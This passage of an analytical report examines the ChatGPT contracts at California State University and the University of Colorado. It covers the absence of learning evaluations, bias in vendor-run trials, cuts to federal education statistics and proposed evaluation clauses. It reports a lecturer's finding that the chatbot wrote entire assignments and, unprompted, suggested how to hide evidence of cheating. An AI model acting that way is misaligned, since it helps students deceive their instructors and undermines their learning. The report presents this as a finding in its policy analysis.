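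CSU says it "will measure the impact of AI on learning outcomes and operations", but does not specify a date, test or evaluator. The university's generative AI advisory committee, which includes students and faculty, unanimously recommended renewal. This is evidence that CSU consulted students and faculty, but a committee without learning data could not have judged the effect on learning.

By September, about 47% of students and staff had activated an account, according to *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (Torres, 2026). In *Paying the Costs of AI Centrism* (2026), San Francisco State University professors Lincoln and Kenney call the scheme an "unregulated experiment" on working-class students. The scheme has no comparison group or agreed outcome, both of which it would need to be useful as an experiment. CSU paid for only 40,000 users in the first half of 2025 and expanded to 500,000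 that July, according to LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT*. If CSU had assigned the early accounts by lottery, it could have compared the exam results of students with and without them.

### The University of Colorado

The University of Colorado (CU) announced an agreement with OpenAI in February 2026. The university's *ChatGPT Edu soon to be available for eligible CU faculty* states that licences for 100,000 users cost $2 million a year, which is $6 million over three years if CU renews each year. News reports often give the price as $2 million for all three years. The central administration pays for the first year and the four campuses pay after that.

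A working group of ten, including three professors, recommended OpenAI. None of the professors came from Boulder, the best-known campus, whose two representatives came from the contracts and information technology offices (Boulder Reporting Lab, 2026). The group's principles for judging vendors included privacy, fairness, security and transparency, but not evidence that the product helps students learn.

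About 800 people signed an open letter against the deal. In March, CU postponed student access from 31 March to 14 August, citing faculty concerns about disruption to the learning environment. CU strengthened the compulsory training during the delay, according to Axios' *CU rolls out ChatGPT amid continuing concerns* (2026), but it did not produce a plan to measure learning.

CU's leaders made a clearer promise than CSU's. In *Provost Ann Stevens answers questions on CU system-ChatGPT agreement* (2026), Stevens wrote that "evidence of academic value", faculty input and shared governance would inform future decisions, but she did not define academic value. At a meeting on the Denver campus, instructors asked how the university would know whether AI improved learning, since better grades or pass rates might only show that AI was doing the work (CPR News' *CU faculty, staff and students push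 back against university-controlled AI rollout*, 2026). The grade studies suggest that this concern is justified.

CU Boulder has published a list of the data it collects on each user. The list includes name, department, number of messages, rank by number of messages, and credits used, but nothing about learning. Staff can see these records for only 90 days, so unless someone saves them, August's figures disappear in November, before the end-of-term exams. CU says it will publish use statistics only as totals.

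The timetable makes a proper evaluation even harder. Alastair Norcross, who chaired the Boulder Faculty Assembly, said in April that the contract ran for a year from January and that each campus would decide whether to renew (Boulder Faculty Assembly's *BFA Special Assembly Meeting Minutes*, 2026). Students will therefore have had the tool for only one term when the first decision is due. The evidence by then will be mostly opinion, from campus working groups and a faculty survey planned for November.

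At the same meeting, Jonathan Lack, who teaches cinema studies, said that when he tested the product, it wrote entire assignments on request and once suggested, unprompted, how to hide evidence of cheating. He found no more safeguards against cheating than in the free version. One lecturer's informal tests suggest that CU has bought something closer to GPT Base than to GPT Tutor. Joshua Nunziato, of the business school, replied that the debate lacked data and that stronger models had improved his students' work.

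Jed Brown, a computer scientist, said the contract requires CU to indemnify OpenAI, which means covering certain legal costs for the company. He said this gives CU a conflict of interest if the chatbot harms someone, and gave suicide and stalking as examples. Lawsuits over lost learning seem much less likely, so the requirement probably adds little to the pressure to overlook poor results.

| | California State University | University of Colorado |
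|---|---|---|
| Price | $17 million for 18 months, then $13 million a year | About $2 million a year |
| Users covered | 675,000 | 100,000 |
| Monthly price per user | $1.60 | $1.67 |
| Promise about learning | To measure the effect at an unstated date | To consider "evidence of academic value" |
| Data collected so far | Accounts, training, opinions | Accounts, messages, opinions |
| Who would publish | CSU | CU for use; the faculty assembly for its surveys |
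| Chance to leave | Every year, with notice | Every year |

Universities are still signing deals with AI companies. The University of California announced a $1.2 million-a-year deal with OpenAI in November 2026 (Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs*, 2026). LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that faculty called the deal unwise.

### Trials that vendors run or pay for

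In 2020, Rebecca Wolf and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University analysed education studies from the What Works Clearinghouse and found that gains were about 70% larger in evaluations that a programme's developer had run or commissioned than in independent ones. The difference did not appear to be due simply to better programmes. Developers may choose favourable schools, support them more closely or leave disappointing trials unpublished.

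If the same inflation applied to Google's Sierra Leone trial, the gain of 0.258 SD would shrink to about 0.15 SD. That correction may be too large, because Google took precautions against bias.

There are too few trials of AI tutors to repeat Wolf's comparison. The nearest equivalent is a pair of studies of Khan Academy. Khan Academy's own study reported a gain almost twice as large as the independent trial in Tennessee estimated for full participation. The gap may come from the Tennessee trial's stricter design, but a company has little reason to pay for a design likely to show a smaller gain.

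Vendors have also published results that went against their own interests, as McGraw Hill's researchers did with ALEKS. A more common problem is that companies choose what to count, as OpenAI did in its figures on self-testing.

### Cuts to American education statistics

Public statistics matter more when universities and companies do not measure learning themselves. In February 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, cancelled 89 contracts at the Institute of Education Sciences, the Education Department's research arm. The administration valued the contracts at about $900 million. The department laid off nearly half its staff the next month, and the National Center for Education Statistics, which runs the national NAEP tests, went from about 100 employees to three, according to The Hechinger Report.

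The department also cancelled a NAEP test of 17-year-olds planned for spring 2025. The test would have been the first in its series since 2012, and the students taking it would have had access to ChatGPT for more than two years. The cancelled contracts included work on the What Works Clearinghouse, whose standards the Stanford reviewers adapted to screen AI studies. The department later moved to restart some of the contracts.

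These cuts are weak evidence that officials wanted to hide harm from AI. They affected research on many subjects, and Congress still requires NAEP tests in reading and mathematics every two years. But the same administration issued an order in April 2025 promoting AI in schools, so it was encouraging AI use while reducing the government's ability to measure its effects.

### Interests on the other side

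Many unwelcome findings have reached the public. The OECD reported lower science scores among students who often had AI draft their work, and a World Bank manager publicised the losses in the Chinese county although the bank's own trial in Nigeria had been favourable. The clearest counterexample is the University of Maryland, which asked for a trial of its own AI assistant. Its researchers then published the poor results.

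Publication bias and careless analysis can exaggerate AI's benefits even without institutional pressure. The best-known overstatement, Wang and Fan's retracted review, did not come from a vendor or a university defending a contract.

Alarming results also attract attention. News outlets gave far more prominence to the Chinese study's largest losses than to its average ones, and the MIT brain-recording study became famous despite offering very little evidence about learning. A researcher who finds harm may therefore gain enough reputation to make up for the goodwill they lose from their university.

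Critics of the contracts also have their own interests. The California Faculty Association's *CFA Leader Voices Concerns Over CSU AI Implementation at Oversight Hearing* records that the union filed an unfair practice charge less than a month after CSU's announcement, because management had not negotiated over the effects on faculty. The union's job is to protect its members' working conditions, which is a different aim from measuring what students learn. In Colorado, the Boulder Faculty Assembly's *Synthesis of OpenAI Contract Comments* recommends spending the renewal money on faculty training and better AI tools instead of renewing. Before the April meeting, 82% of the faculty who answered a questionnaire had a major issue with the contract, but people with strong objections are the most likely to reply.

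Some news outlets covering this subject also receive outside funding. Axios discloses that it has a licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI, which helped fund its expansion into four cities. NPR discloses that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and the Omidyar Network supported its report on CSU.

### Safeguards

The simplest protection against results being hidden or played down is for a university to register its study publicly before term begins, recording which students it will compare, which test they will take without AI and when it will publish. But registration cannot make a university run a study.

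Outside researchers also need data, which raises a privacy problem. Faculty in Colorado want evidence about learning but object to OpenAI and the university collecting records of what students type. Random assignment avoids much of this conflict. If a university chooses at random which courses use AI and how, researchers can compare the groups using only each course's assignment and its students' marks, with names removed, without reading any conversations.

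Drawing lots for accounts would be less useful, because students without one can use the free version. Suppose that a CSU account raised the share of students who outsource coursework from 30% to 35%, and that outsourcing costs 0.4 SD. The two groups would then differ by only 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 SD. With the usual standards of reliability, the number of students needed is:

students per group = 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.02)² = 39,200

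CSU is one of the few universities large enough for such a trial. It would learn more, at lower cost, by randomly assigning sections of large courses to different rules for using AI and giving every section the same supervised exam.

An evaluation clause in the contract would address the failure to measure most directly. It would make renewal depend on a published study and specify the test, the comparison and the deadline. The university would choose and pay an outside evaluator, and the vendor would have no say over publication. Two percent of CSU's annual fee would provide $260,000 a year, more than five times the average faculty grant. The same share of Colorado's fee is only $40,000, so smaller systems would do better to pool their money.

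Legislators could require such clauses. California's AB 2392, as it stood in May 2026, would have CSU and the community colleges help develop standards for AI training and procurement by January 2028 (Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 2392*, 2026). By then, CSU will be halfway through its new contract. Universities can also change a contract before it expires, without waiting for a law. CU changed its agreement in March 2026, rewriting the section on student data after faculty objected.
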